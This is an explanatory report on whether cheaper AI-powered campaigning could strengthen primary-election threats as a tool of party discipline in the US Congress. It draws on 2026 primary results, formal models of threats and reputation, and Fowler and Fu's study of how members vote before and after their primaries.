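# Will cheap AI campaigning make primary threats a stronger tool for enforcing party loyalty?

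## What is a primary threat?

In the United States, voters rather than party leaders choose most candidates for Congress, through primary elections. These are mostly held between March and September of an election year, before the general election in November. A sitting member, or incumbent, who wants another term must win the party's nomination again every two years in the House of Representatives (435 members) and every six years in the Senate (100 members). A member can therefore lose the seat to a challenger from the same party without facing the other party's candidate.

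A primary threat is the possibility, stated or only feared, that someone will back a serious challenger against an incumbent in the primary. The sponsor, whoever would endorse or pay for the challenger, may be a president, a party leader, a donor, an interest group or a faction. Sponsors usually want to change how the incumbent votes, and threatening is much cheaper than campaigning. But the threat depends on the campaign that could follow, which costs money. AI tools can now write fundraising appeals, make advertisements, research opponents and talk to voters, and they may strengthen the threat if they make that campaign cheaper.

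AI campaigning is the use of such tools. It is separate from the money that AI companies, their executives and their investors spend on elections to influence AI policy, since that money can also buy a television advertisement that uses no AI.

### Who votes in a primary

Wisconsin adopted the first primaries in 1904, according to Ballotpedia's *Blueprints of Democracy* (2026), and states still have different rules about who may vote in them. In a closed primary, only voters registered with a party may vote in its primary. A semi-closed primary also admits voters with no party affiliation, and an open primary admits any voter. The federal Election Assistance Commission, in *Primary Election Types* (2025), counts 10 states and Washington, D.C. as closed, 22 states as open or open to unaffiliated voters, and 13 as something in between. In some of those 13, the state party decides whether to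 admit unaffiliated voters. Rules can also differ between parties in the same state. In West Virginia in 2026, the Republicans held a closed primary while the Democrats still admitted independents.

The other five states use different systems. California and Washington put candidates of all parties on a single ballot and send the top two to the general election, and Alaska sends the top four. Williams explains in *With Super Tuesday Looming, States Amend Their Primaries* that the primary then no longer chooses each party's nominee. Two candidates of one party can meet in November, and a major party can have no candidate in the general election. Such systems are rare for Congress. Unite America's *Types of Primary Systems, Explained* put the number of states with party primaries for congressional offices at 47, before Louisiana returned to a single ballot for its 2026 House races.

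These rules determine whom a challenger has to persuade. In a closed primary, only registered party members can vote. In a top-two state, an incumbent who has lost the support of loyal party voters can seek votes from others. The share of the vote needed to win also varies. Texas requires a majority and otherwise holds a runoff between the top two candidates, while two challengers in New York and Colorado unseated House incumbents in 2026 with just over 49 percent. *Do Primary Elections Exacerbate Congressional Polarization?*, by the political scientists Fowler and Fu, cites earlier research that finds primary voters only modestly more ideologically extreme than general-election voters.

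### Why the primary can be the election that counts

A seat is safe when one party is so far ahead that its nominee is almost certain to win in November. Many seats are safe. In November 2024, 67 percent of the House incumbents on the ballot won with at least 60 percent of the two-party vote, according to figures from Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank. This is probably partly because Americans now seldom split their votes between parties. In 1984, 190 of the 435 House districts backed one party for president and the other for the House, compared with 16 in 2024. In 38 House races that year, one of the two major parties had no candidate, according to Ballotpedia's *Annual Congressional Competitiveness Report, 2024* (2024).

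House incumbents lose more often in general elections than in primaries. Brookings figures for 1996 to 2022 add up to 243 incumbents beaten in November and 75 beaten in primaries. But the November losses come in districts where the parties are close. A member whose district reliably gives their party 70 percent of the vote has little to fear from the other party, so the primary is the only election they are at real risk of losing.

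### Threats, challenges and defeats

A primary challenge is an actual candidacy against an incumbent, and most challenges fail. Ballotpedia found that 411 members of Congress sought renomination in 2024, and 196 of them had contested primaries. Four of those 196, all House members, lost, or about 2%. Many challengers raise too little money to worry the incumbent, so this report uses "viable challenger" only for one with enough resources that the incumbent has to take the race seriously.

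A primary challenge can hurt an incumbent even if it fails. In Massachusetts in September 2026, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Stephen Lynch and Richard Neal all won renomination against primary opponents, according to PBS's *Massachusetts Sen. Markey wins primary over opponent who called for generational change*. Lynch's opponent, Patrick Roath, had used a debate to attack him for opposing the Affordable Care Act, the Democrats' health insurance law, in 2010 and for supporting an immigration bill in 2025, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Ten U.S. House incumbents have lost primaries to non-incumbents this year*. Both were roll-call votes, which record each member's choice. A legislator deciding how to vote can expect a future rival to bring up that choice, as Roath did sixteen years after Lynch's health care vote.

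Threats are much harder to count than challenges. If a threat works, the incumbent complies and the rival never files, so nothing shows up in the election returns. A low number of defeats could mean that threats are empty, or that they are so frightening that nobody dares to test them. Incumbents care whether a threat is credible, meaning whether they expect the sponsor to carry it out if they don't comply.

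The distinction also separates two ways primaries can change a legislature. Fear of a challenge may change how a sitting member behaves, which political scientists call an incentive effect. A defeat changes who holds the seat, which is a selection effect. A sponsor who wants a particular vote next month is seeking an incentive effect.

### Loyalty and extremity

Moving toward the party line is different from moving toward the ideological edge, although people often talk as if a primary threat always pushed legislators in both directions at once. Fowler and Fu measure the two separately. They call a vote partisan if it matches the majority of the member's own party, and extreme if a Republican takes the conservative side or a Democrat the liberal side. They identify the conservative and liberal sides from how members vote across all bills. By these measures, 92 percent of House votes from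 1995 to 2022 were partisan and 78 percent were extreme. The correlation between the two was only about 0.31, on a scale where 1 would mean that they always moved together.

In their example of how party loyalty differs from ideological extremity, every Democrat and most Republicans support a bill. A yes vote is then most likely the liberal position. Republicans who vote yes are loyal and moderate, while those who vote no are disloyal and extreme, because they have taken the more conservative position against most of their party.

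Real members fit both descriptions. Joe Crowley, a senior New York Democrat who lost a primary in 2018, was loyal but moderate. In Fowler and Fu's reading, Crowley's opponents objected to his moderation and, if anything, thought he was too partisan. Fowler and Fu say the same of Eric Cantor, the House Republican leader from Virginia who lost in 2014. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, was the reverse, a hard-liner on public spending who voted against the party's main tax and spending bill in 2025 because, he said, it would add to the deficit.

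The effect of a primary threat depends heavily on who makes it. A president who threatens a rebel wants loyalty, while a faction that thinks the party's leaders are too soft wants nearly the opposite. A member who gives in to the faction may vote against those leaders more often.

### How often incumbents lose

Incumbents rarely lose primaries. Fowler and Fu put the average at about four House members per election year from 1996 to 2022. Brookings figures for the same fourteen elections give a slightly higher average of 5.4, or roughly 1.4 percent of the members who sought another term. Most of the gap comes from 2002, 2012 and 2022, when districts had just been redrawn after the census. Redrawing can put two incumbents in the same district, so that one has to lose. Without those three years, the average is 3.6. In the Senate, no incumbent lost a regular primary from 2014 through 2024.

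Primary defeats in 2026 were well above that average. NPR's *A tumultuous congressional primary season closes with record departures and defeats* (2026) counted 13 beaten incumbents by mid-September, 11 in the House and two in the Senate. The earlier averages cover only the House, so the fair comparison is 11 against four or five. One of the senators, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, was the first elected senator to lose a primary in 14 years, according to Cook Political Report's *Louisiana Senate* (2026). Sources differ slightly on the House total. National Journal's *Measuring the anti-incumbent wave* (2026) counts 12, while Ballotpedia (2026) names 11, seven Democrats and four Republicans. The Green Papers' *119th Congress (2025-2027)* has the same split.

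NPR made its count before Louisiana voted, but the results there leave the total at 13. The Supreme Court had struck down the state's congressional map in April, and the state moved its House primaries to 3 November, with all candidates on one ballot and a runoff on 12 December for any race without a majority winner. Four incumbents kept their seats, as WBRZ's *Incumbents keep 4 Congressional seats, two districts headed to run-off elections* (2026) reported. The 5th and 6th Districts went to runoffs, but neither has an incumbent running, because the sitting members chose to run for other offices, as Ballotpedia's *Thirty-nine candidates are running for Louisiana’s six U.S. House districts* (2026) explains.

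Not all 13 defeats were punishments for disloyalty. Several states redrew their districts in the middle of the decade, and the new Texas map put two House Democrats into the same seat. Redistricting also helped to defeat a Tennessee Republican. But Axios' *2026 is turning into a bloodbath for safe-seat House Democrats* (2026) attributed only one of the Democratic losses up to early August to the new maps. Calls for younger members played a larger part. John Larson of Connecticut, aged 78, lost to a 47-year-old who built the campaign on generational change. Axios' *Older Democrats walloped by midterms anti-establishment revolt* (2026) reported that by mid-August the year had tied with 2012 as the worst of the century for Democratic incumbents in primaries. Three of the seven Democrats lost to challengers backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, a left-wing organisation, and those defeats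 look more like insurgency than party discipline.

Among the four House Republicans, only Massie lost to a challenger whom President Donald Trump had endorsed. Two of the other three lost despite having Trump's endorsement, one of them during an ethics investigation. The 2026 total is good evidence that incumbents were more vulnerable than usual, but much weaker evidence that sponsors had become better at enforcing loyalty. On its own, it doesn't show whether AI had any effect.

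### Where leaders control the nomination

In many other democracies, a party leader can punish a rebel without having to win a primary. Under closed-list proportional representation, which Spain uses for its lower house, the party ranks its candidates and can move a rebel down the list or off it. In Britain in September 2019, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, expelled 21 Conservative members of parliament from the parliamentary party for voting against the government over Brexit, and those he did not readmit could not stand as Conservatives in that December's election. American parties once had something closer to this power, because party conventions chose the nominees before primaries replaced them. In Connecticut, conventions still often settle the nomination and the primaries that follow are typically uncontested, though Larson lost in a Connecticut primary. Elsewhere in the United States,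 a party leader who wants to remove a member has to find a challenger and persuade enough primary voters, which a donor or an outside group can also try to do.

### From cheaper campaigns to obedient votes

That need to persuade voters is where the cost of campaigning comes in, and with it AI. For AI to make primary threats a stronger tool of party loyalty, four things have to happen in turn:

1. AI tools lower the cost of running a serious campaign against an incumbent.
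2. At the lower cost, sponsors can afford challenges that they could not afford before, so more of their threats become credible.
3. Legislators notice this and raise their own estimate of the danger.
4. To avoid the danger, they vote as the sponsor wishes.

Any of the four steps can fail. If sponsors lack good candidates or a president's endorsement rather than money, cheaper advertisements will produce few new viable challengers. Incumbents can also buy the same tools. Legislators who already fear a primary defeat, which happens to one or two in a hundred of them, may not react much if the risk rises slightly. Even if all four steps hold, legislators will be obeying the sponsor, which amounts to party loyalty only when the sponsor wants the same votes as the party's majority or its leader.

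## How can a threat that is never carried out change a vote?

A legislator under a primary threat has to compare two costs. Defying the sponsor may bring a challenger, and the challenger may win. Conforming means casting a vote that the legislator, or the voters back home, would have preferred to go the other way. The legislator conforms if defiance has the larger expected cost:

q × Δp × L > d

Here q is the chance that the sponsor acts, Δp is the added risk of defeat if that happens, L is the value of the seat to the legislator, and d is what the legislator loses by conforming. L and d are in the same units, which can be any measure of what the legislator cares about. Because the terms on the left multiply, a threat fails if any of them is close to zero. For example, Δp is tiny if a furious donor has no plausible candidate, and L is near zero for a legislator who already plans to retire.

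The sponsor decides whether to mount a challenge only after the vote. A challenge costs c and brings a benefit B, which includes the chance of getting a friendlier member and the effect on the sponsor's reputation with other legislators. The sponsor acts if B is at least as large as c. When legislators estimate q, they are guessing whether this condition will hold, so the cost of a campaign can affect a vote even if nobody runs one.

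### A worked example

As an illustration, let L = 100, Δp = 0.10, d = 6 and B = $1.5 million. If a serious challenge costs $2 million, the sponsor would be $500,000 worse off for going ahead. A legislator who can work this out sets q at zero and ignores the threat. If the cost falls to $1.4 million, the sponsor would gain $100,000 by going ahead, so q rises to 1. The legislator's expected loss from defiance is now 0.10 × 100 = 10, while the loss from conforming is still 6. The legislator therefore conforms, no challenger files, and the sponsor keeps the $1.4 million.

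Cheaper campaigning changes votes only where a challenge used to cost more than B, the most the sponsor would pay, and now costs less. A fall from $5 million to $2 million would change nothing because the challenge would still cost more than B. Neither would a further fall from $1.4 million to $200,000, because the threat was already credible at $1.4 million.

Real legislators don't know B, so q changes gradually with the cost of carrying out the threat, and the sponsor can bluff. Suppose the legislator thinks B is equally likely to be anywhere between $1 million and $3 million. At a cost of $2 million, q is 0.5 and the expected loss is 5, so the legislator defies the sponsor. At $1.4 million, q is 0.8 and the legislator conforms. At $1.7 million, q is 0.65 and the expected loss is 6.5, just enough for the legislator to conform, although this sponsor, with a true B of $1.5 million, would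 not have carried out the threat.

Cheap tools can also weaken the threat. Suppose the legislator gets the same tools, answers every attack within the hour, and so cuts the added risk of defeat from 0.10 to 0.05. Even if the sponsor is certain to act, defying now carries an expected loss of only 5, less than the loss of 6 from conforming, so the legislator defies. If most of B comes from reputation, the sponsor may still run the challenge, even though the threat didn't change the vote. If B depends mainly on winning, it shrinks along with Δp, and the threat may become empty again. Whether the sponsor or the legislator gains more from cheaper tools is an empirical question.

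### Credibility and reputation

The problem with this kind of threat is that the sponsor carries it out after the vote, when spending $1.4 million on a challenger won't change how the legislator voted. Suppose that replacing this one member is worth only $0.3 million of the $1.5 million, and that the other $1.2 million comes from being feared by other members. A sponsor with no future votes to influence would then fund a challenger only if it cost $0.3 million or less. Most of the threat's credibility in this example therefore comes from deterrence, the use of one punishment to discourage others from defying the sponsor.

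Early formal work left this problem aside. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models a policymaker who wants re-election. Without pressure groups, that wish always produces good policy. When "nasty" groups can harass the policymaker, it does so only in some circumstances, so an honest and able leader may adopt a bad policy. Corruption can't explain this result, because the groups can't offer bribes and every politician in the model is honest. The model also implies that the public should want to make harassment more expensive and holding office more rewarding. It gives political parties a role in protecting their members, although in a primary the party or its leader may be making the threat.

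The main objection to the model is that it assumes groups will carry out their threats. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella raise this objection to their own earlier work in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (2005) and try to answer it. They extend a 1982 model of reputation by the economists Kreps and Wilson so that one group deals with a series of officials. The group offers each official a payment for a favour and can punish a refusal, though punishing also harms the group. Each official can see how the group treated earlier ones, but doesn't know whether it is "tough" and always punishes a refusal, or "weak" and punishes only when it benefits from doing so.

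A weak group then has a reason to imitate a tough one. If it lets a refusal pass, every later official learns that it is weak and demands full price, whereas punishing the refusal keeps them afraid. With many officials still to come, punishing is worthwhile even when hardly anyone believes that the group is tough. In the example that Dal Bó and colleagues plot, punishing lowers the group's payoff by 1 and the official's by 1.3. With ten officials left, their formula implies that a weak group will punish a refusal for certain if officials think there is at least a 0.1 percent chance that it is tough. That threshold rises to about 6 percent with five officials left and 77 percent with two. A weak group never punishes the last official, because there are no later officials to deter.

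Halving the cost of punishment in the same example lowers the belief the group needs with five officials left from about 6 percent to 0.8 percent. Cheap campaigning could therefore be most helpful to sponsors whom few people now take seriously, as long as they expect to be around for a while. This is an inference from a stylised model, which assumes that punishment hurts just as much when it becomes cheaper.

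Dal Bó and colleagues say that their game may have other equilibria, so reputation can make a threat credible but won't necessarily do so. The officials in their model also see exactly who refused and who suffered for it. The reason for a primary challenge is less clear. An incumbent may draw a challenger because of age, a scandal or a new district map, and colleagues may disagree about whether a particular vote had anything to do with it. If they can't tell that the challenge was a punishment, it does little for the sponsor's reputation.

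Besides building a reputation, a sponsor can make a threat credible by paying part of the cost in advance, as Dal Bó and colleagues note of an older model of extortion. Suppose the sponsor of the $2 million challenge in the example has already spent $0.6 million on polling, research and a candidate's exploratory work. The remaining cost is $1.4 million, which is less than B, so the threat is now credible. Publicly raising money for a challenge may work the same way if the donors gave for that purpose and the sponsor couldn't easily use the money for something else.

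### One war chest, many legislators

If a threat works, the sponsor keeps its money and can use it to threaten someone else. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, use this point to explain why interest groups spend so little on American politics compared with what they seem to get, which has long puzzled economists. The sugar industry gained over $1 billion from federal protection in 1998, while its political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money on elections, contributed $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. Chamon and Kaplan argue that the contributions we see are small compared with the money groups could have given to an opponent.

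The model has two candidates in a general election and one interest group that wants a particular policy. Voters dislike the policy, but campaign spending sways some of them. The group first announces what it will pay each candidate, depending on what both candidates do, and everyone treats the announcement as binding. The candidates, who care only about winning, then choose how far to support the policy.

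Suppose the group offers the stronger candidate $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. This gives her as much reason to agree as a plain offer of $12,000 would. If she agrees, the group spends only the $2,000. In a close race, it may be able to win both candidates' support without spending anything, by threatening each with a gift to the other. In a lopsided race, threats against the weaker candidate are of little use, so the group concentrates its money and threats on the likely winner.

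A PAC can use the same reserve to threaten many candidates at once. Chamon and Kaplan found 17 sugar PACs with a combined $800,000 in reserve. If every House winner had to fear that all of it would go to an opponent, the threats would total 435 × $800,000, or $348 million. The legal limits of the time allowed much less. Eleven of the PACs had enough to give an opponent the $10,000 maximum, which comes to $110,000 per race and $48 million across the House. That is still 40 times what the sugar PACs actually gave in House races.

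They tested some of the model's predictions on House elections from 1984 to 1990, using PACs that divided their money between the parties. Standard models predict that such PACs will back both sides equally in very close races. But even in the closest races, only 7.4 percent of these PACs' contributions was money that a PAC gave to one candidate and cancelled out by giving to the other. These PACs also gave more to lopsided winners than to candidates in close races, an average of about $182,000 versus $133,000 in 2010 dollars. Both patterns fit the theory, but the second is weak evidence of threats because a donor who only wanted a hearing from the eventual member would also give to sure winners.

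Tobacco PACs provide some direct evidence of retaliation. In 1990 they divided their money almost evenly between the parties. After Democrats supported laws and lawsuits that hurt the industry, the Democratic share fell to 33 percent in 1994 and 21 percent in 1998, while the PACs' total contributions nearly quadrupled.

Like *Capture by Threat*, Chamon and Kaplan's model treats the sponsor's announcement as binding, which assumes away the temptation to save the money once a candidate has refused. Chamon and Kaplan also acknowledge that groups often punish incumbents in primaries, which their model leaves out. In a primary, the sponsor may have to find a challenger first, whereas in a general election there is already an opponent to fund. Small contributions also have a simpler explanation. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, describes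 the view that donors get little leverage for their money because a single contribution is only weakly linked to an election result or a legislator's decision. On that view, there is little hidden influence behind the contributions we see.

Still, the theory has an implication for cheaper campaigns. Court decisions in 2010 removed the limits on independent election spending and so allowed super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Chamon and Kaplan predict that this increases the influence of interest groups, but that large groups may spend less, because a bigger threat can replace a contribution. A tool that makes each dollar move more votes should have a similar effect in their model, provided that only the sponsor's side has it. Actual political funds are now far larger than the sugar industry's, including that of Fairshake,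 a super PAC funded mainly by the cryptocurrency industry.

### Safety in numbers

The $348 million figure counts the same $800,000 once for every member of the House. Each member may be right to fear the full $800,000, but only if few others defy the party at the same time.

Suppose the sponsor in the worked example has $7 million, enough for five challenges at $1.4 million each. It will spend the money if it has to, and it picks its targets at random among those who defy it. A lone rebel is certain to be a target. If eight members rebel, each has a five in eight chance of being targeted and an expected loss of 6.25, which is still above 6, so each would rather have conformed. If nine rebel, the expected loss falls to about 5.6, and each is better off having rebelled.

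The same war chest can leave members conforming or rebelling, depending on what they expect of each other. A member who expects everyone else to conform won't want to rebel alone, but one who expects at least eight colleagues to rebel does better by joining them. This gives would-be rebels a reason to make public pledges together, and the sponsor a reason to target them early, one at a time.

When campaigns are cheaper, more members must rebel together to be safe. At $0.7 million per challenge, the same $7 million pays for ten challenges, and rebels need 17 members rather than nine. This holds only if money limits how many challenges the sponsor can mount. If the sponsor can find only five plausible challengers, rebels still need just nine members even when the price of advertising halves.

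A sponsor with money for only one primary challenge can also discipline many members by publishing a ranked list and promising to challenge the highest-ranked member who defies it. The first member is certain to be challenged for defiance, so they conform. The second member foresees this, realizes that they would be challenged instead, and conforms too. The same reasoning applies to everyone else on the list, provided that they all believe the sponsor and trust each other to follow the logic. That is a lot to ask of a legislature, and if one stubborn member near the top defies the sponsor anyway, challenging that member uses up the money and everyone below can defy it without being challenged.

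### Threats from opposite directions

So far there has been only one sponsor, but *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) gives a reason to expect more when threats become cheap. The title, Spanish for "silver or lead", refers to the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges. The paper's model also covers milder punishments, such as smear campaigns and paid negative advertising. A group can combine a reward with a threat, and the official gives in if the two together outweigh what the official would lose by giving in. Unlike a reward, which the group has to pay when the official gives in, a threatened punishment costs it money only when the official refuses.

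If threats become cheaper, groups that already used them threaten more and pay less. Groups with smaller stakes, which previously found influence too expensive, join in. Holding office becomes less attractive, so able people are more likely to stay out of politics. In the model, threats are again credible and each official deals with only one group, so it doesn't cover cases in which two newly active groups want opposite things.

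Suppose a party leader demands a yes vote and a faction within the party demands a no. The legislator would prefer to vote no. Voting yes removes the leader's threat but brings on the faction's. If both are certain to carry out their threats, and each would add 0.10 to the risk of defeat, the legislator faces an expected loss of 10 either way. Voting yes no longer makes the seat any safer, and the legislator would still give up 6 by doing so, so the legislator votes no. The faction can have this effect even if it is weaker than the leader. If its challenge would add only 0.04, voting yes lowers the expected loss by 10 − 4 = 6, which is no more than the legislator gives up by voting yes. Cheap tools available to every faction could therefore reduce the leader's control over legislators even while making them more frightened.

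Palfrey (1984), in *Spatial Equilibrium with Entry*, studies something similar in competition between parties. Two established parties choose their platforms expecting a third to enter after them and seek as many votes as it can get. If voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and each votes for the nearest party, two parties with no rival to fear would both move to the middle. When they expect a third, they move apart, to 0.25 and 0.75. The entrant then takes a position between them, gets a quarter of the vote and loses.

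The parties stay at these positions because of how the entrant would respond if they moved. If the left-hand party shifted from 0.25 to 0.30 to attract voters in the centre, the entrant would do best just to its left, with 30 percent of the vote. The party's own share would drop from 37.5 percent to 22.5 percent. This is a flanking threat, because the party would lose votes to an entrant on its outer side. At 0.25, the party faces a threat from both directions, because the entrant would do equally well on the party's outer side or in the centre.

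The main objection to Palfrey's result is that his third party enters even though it will lose. If possible entrants would rather stay out than lose, the separation between the two parties disappears. Later work partly answers this objection. Osborne (2000), in *Entry-Deterring Policy Differentiation by Electoral Candidates*, studies candidates who want only to maximise their chance of winning and aren't sure what voters want. With enough uncertainty, two of them may take distinct positions and the third may never run. *Electoral Competition with Entry* (1999) extends Palfrey's approach to many districts at once and also finds that two parties take positions away from the centre and leave no room for another. In both cases, the possibility of another entrant can help to keep the two positions apart even if nobody else runs.

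Palfrey's assumption seems less strange in a primary, where a sponsor may willingly pay for a candidate who will lose if the campaign frightens other politicians. But the parties in his model compete for the whole electorate, and the threat changes their ideological positions rather than their loyalty to anyone.

### Why the record understates threats

The cases in the worked example would look as follows to someone who could see only campaign filings and spending reports.

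| Case | Expected loss from defying | The legislator | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge costs $2 million | 0 | Defies | No challenge, no spending |
| Challenge costs $1.4 million | 10 | Conforms | No challenge, no spending |
| Same cost, but the incumbent has the same tools | 5 | Defies | A challenge, if the sponsor still finds it worthwhile |
| Same cost, and an equal sponsor threatens the other way | 10, but conforming also risks 10 | Defies the first sponsor | A challenge from the first sponsor |

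A completely effective threat leaves the same record as an empty one, because in both cases no primary challenge takes place. A challenge often means that a threat failed, so the number of challenges can rise while obedience falls. Many threats are never even stated, because a legislator who can guess what a sponsor wants may comply without being asked.

The primary challenges that do happen are also a poor sample for judging how members respond to threats. In the reputation model of Dal Bó and colleagues, some officials can't accept any offer from the group pressuring them, and in equilibrium they are the only ones who refuse and are punished. If every official could accept, the group would never have to punish anyone. Primary challenges may likewise fall mostly on members with unusually firm convictions.

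To tell whether a threat works, researchers have to look at how members vote when the risk of a primary challenge changes.

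## Do legislators vote differently when they fear a primary?

States hold their congressional primaries on different dates, so for about six months of every election year, some members of Congress have already won their party's nomination while others are still campaigning for it. If fear of losing a primary changes how members vote, the two groups should vote differently.

Early attempts to detect such an effect had trouble with measurement. Boatright's *Getting Primaried* (2009) sorted the reasons for primary challenges from 1970 to 2008, and his 2013 book with the same main title reported that competitive primaries had no effect on roll-call voting. But as Fowler and Fu point out, the 2013 book used DW-NOMINATE scores, a standard liberal-to-conservative scale that doesn't let a member's position move freely over time. On that scale, a member who voted differently for six months because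 of a primary threat and then went back to their usual voting would look much the same as one who never changed. Boatright's null result is therefore weak evidence against a temporary effect.

Barry Burden's study of the House in the early 1990s compared voting before and after the primaries, but later writers disagree about what it found. Fowler and Fu say it found no meaningful change, while Schönenberger (2024), in *Strategic Policy Responsiveness to Opponent Platforms*, says it found more moderate voting after the primaries. Even a clear shift would have been hard to interpret, because party leaders choose which bills come to a vote and may choose different ones after the primaries.

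### The same bill, before and after a primary

Fowler and Fu avoid both problems by comparing members of the same party who vote on the same bill. They use about 8 million votes that individual members cast from 1995 to 2022, roughly 7.1 million of them in the House.

Their regression gives every member a separate baseline for each two-year Congress, because some members are always more extreme than others. It also gives every bill a separate baseline for each party, because some bills split a party and others don't. After removing these baselines, called fixed effects, the regression tests whether members vote differently than their own habits and their party colleagues' votes on the same bill would predict, and whether this changes once their primaries are over.

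Suppose a Texas Republican takes the conservative side 2 percentage points more often than a Florida Republican before either has had a primary. Between the Texas primary in March and the Florida primary in August, the gap on bills they both vote on shrinks to 1 point. The estimated effect of the Texas primary would then be a one-point fall in extreme voting. This assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Fowler and Fu found no sign that the voting of members with an approaching primary was already diverging from their colleagues'.

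They found that after the primary, House members became 0.23 percentage points less likely to cast an extreme vote, and senators 0.69 points less likely. Both declines are statistically significant but tiny. The House data average about 1,170 votes per member in each Congress, so a 0.23-point drop across a whole Congress would affect fewer than three of a member's votes.

The effect on polarization is similarly small. House Republicans take the conservative side 55 points more often than House Democrats. If both parties moved 0.23 points toward the centre, the gap would shrink by 0.46 points, or a little under 1 percent.

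The main results for party loyalty are weaker still. After the primary, House members were 0.15 points less likely to vote with the majority of their party, and senators were 0.08 points more likely. Neither result is statistically significant.

Members might also skip awkward votes instead of changing how they vote. Fowler and Fu found that House members were 0.6 percentage points more likely to miss a vote between the filing deadline for challengers and the primary. But moderates, who have the most to hide from a more extreme challenger, were no more likely than others to do so. Perhaps members were away campaigning.

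The results for members with and without a primary opponent are more reassuring. In the House, extreme voting fell by 0.39 points among members who had an opponent and by 0.15 points among those who didn't. In the Senate, it fell by 1.56 points among members with an opponent and by 0.49 points among those without one. In both chambers, only the fall among members with an opponent is statistically significant.

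Retiring members have no primary to fear, so their voting shouldn't change when the date passes. In the Senate it hardly does, but the House estimate for retiring members is 0.21 points, almost the same as the 0.23 for everyone else. Fowler and Fu stress that the retirees' estimate isn't statistically significant, but that is because it is imprecise, and it gives little reason to think that retirees behave differently. Some of the small House effect may therefore have nothing to do with fear of a primary.

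### How much difference does a serious challenger make?

Most primary challengers have little chance of winning, so an average across all members could understate the effect on those in real danger of losing. This matters because AI campaigning might make some of these challengers viable.

Fowler and Fu studied incumbents who won their primaries between 1996 and 2020 and classified each by the strongest opponent they had faced. They defined a viable challenger as one who raised more than $50,000 before the primary. After the primary, extreme voting fell by 0.70 points among House members who had faced a viable challenger and by 0.36 points among those whose challenger had raised less. It fell by 0.91 points among members whose viable challenger was more extreme than they were, based on donors' records.

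The last column of the table shows how much of the 55-point gap between the parties would disappear if every House member's voting changed by the amount in that row.

| House members | Fall in extreme voting after the primary | Share of the party gap |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 0.23 points | 0.8% |
| Those with any primary challenger | 0.39 points | 1.4% |
| Those whose challenger raised $50,000 or less | 0.36 points | 1.3% |
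| Those with a viable challenger | 0.70 points | 2.5% |
| Those with a viable and more extreme challenger | 0.91 points | 3.3% |

If AI tools gave every House member a viable challenger, and they all reacted as members with such challengers have in the past, the primary season would account for about 2.5 percent of the gap. This is a generous assumption, since most members have no challenger. At the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, the figure would be about 4.5 percent for viable challengers and 5.8 percent for those who are also more extreme.

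The difference between viable and weaker challengers is 0.34 points, with a standard error of 0.31, so it could be chance. The difference between extreme and other viable challengers isn't statistically significant either. In the Senate, both differences have the opposite sign, although the estimates are very noisy. The $50,000 threshold also reflects past prices. If campaigning gets much cheaper, a challenger who raises $30,000 may be able to frighten an incumbent.

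The other weakness of this arithmetic is that it averages over more than a thousand votes. A sponsor may care about only one of them, and a threat that changed that vote would barely affect the average. Fowler and Fu do look separately at some of the votes that matter most. The fall was 0.26 points on close House votes, against 0.18 on lopsided ones, and 0.19 on the majority party's priority bills, against 0.23 on other legislation. Neither difference is statistically significant, so there is no sign that the effect is concentrated where leaders most need votes. But these categories are still broad and could easily hide pressure over a single bill.

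House members seem to adjust their voting to the particular opponent they face in a general election. Schönenberger studied incumbents whose opponents had narrowly won the other party's primary, so whether an incumbent faced a moderate or an extremist was largely luck. Those who faced an extremist then voted more moderately, and were 6 to 8 percent more likely to break with their own party on votes that divided the two parties. Only incumbents seeking re-election in competitive districts reacted this way. It is therefore hard to attribute the small effects that Fowler and Fu found to members being unable to change their voting records in an election year.

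Primary challengers may affect what members say in campaigns more than how they vote. In *How Extreme Primary Challengers Increase Polarization in Elections*, Case (2025) used a machine-learning model to score the policy positions on candidates' websites, and compared the same incumbents in 2018 and 2020. Facing an extreme challenger rather than a moderate one was associated with a shift of about 0.24 points toward the extreme on the model's scale. That is close to the gap between a centrist House Republican in the Main Street Partnership and a more conservative one in the Republican Study Committee. Incumbents with moderate challengers moved toward the centre. But a website is much easier to change than a voting record, and Case leaves open how far the shift carries over into legislation.

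### Fear that doesn't end on primary day

The biggest problem with using primary dates is that they capture only the part of the fear that goes away after the primary. A House member who wins a primary in March 2026 has another in 2028. Suppose that fear of primaries raises the number of extreme votes this member casts by 5 percent, and that winning the nomination reduces the increase to 4.8 percent. The design would detect the 0.2-point drop and miss the remaining 4.8 points.

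Members may also stick to positions they took out of fear, because changing them would look like flip-flopping. The regression also can't detect pressure that affects a whole party equally. If a president threatens every Republican who opposes a bill, and those who have already won their primaries are just as worried about the next one, they will all vote the same way. The regression then counts the entire effect as part of the bill's baseline for Republicans. This is a serious limitation for a report about party loyalty, because a party leader's threat is likely to affect the whole party equally.

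Fowler and Fu acknowledge they can't estimate what would happen if primaries disappeared altogether. One of their two reasons for thinking they haven't missed much is that voters seem to put more weight on recent behaviour, so a vote just after a primary should matter less at the next one. That is plausible, but opponents can bring up old votes, as Stephen Lynch's opponent did in Massachusetts in 2026.

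The other reason comes from members who probably won't run again, because the end of the primary should remove nearly all their fear. Fowler and Fu used each member's age and the partisanship of their state or district to predict who would seek another term. The effect was larger among members unlikely to run again. Among senators with a more than 90 percent chance of stopping, extreme voting fell by about 4 points after the primary, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 6 points. From this, Fowler and Fu conclude that fear of primaries explains no more than 20 percent of polarization in Congress.

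In the Senate, at least, the effect for these members is 4 points, nearly six times the average of 0.69, although the paper describes it as only slightly larger than average. The estimate comes from unusual cases, mostly very old senators or those in states that lean toward the other party, and it might not apply to anyone else. Still, "about 1 percent" is best read as the effect of getting past primary day, and the effect of facing primaries throughout a career could be several times larger.

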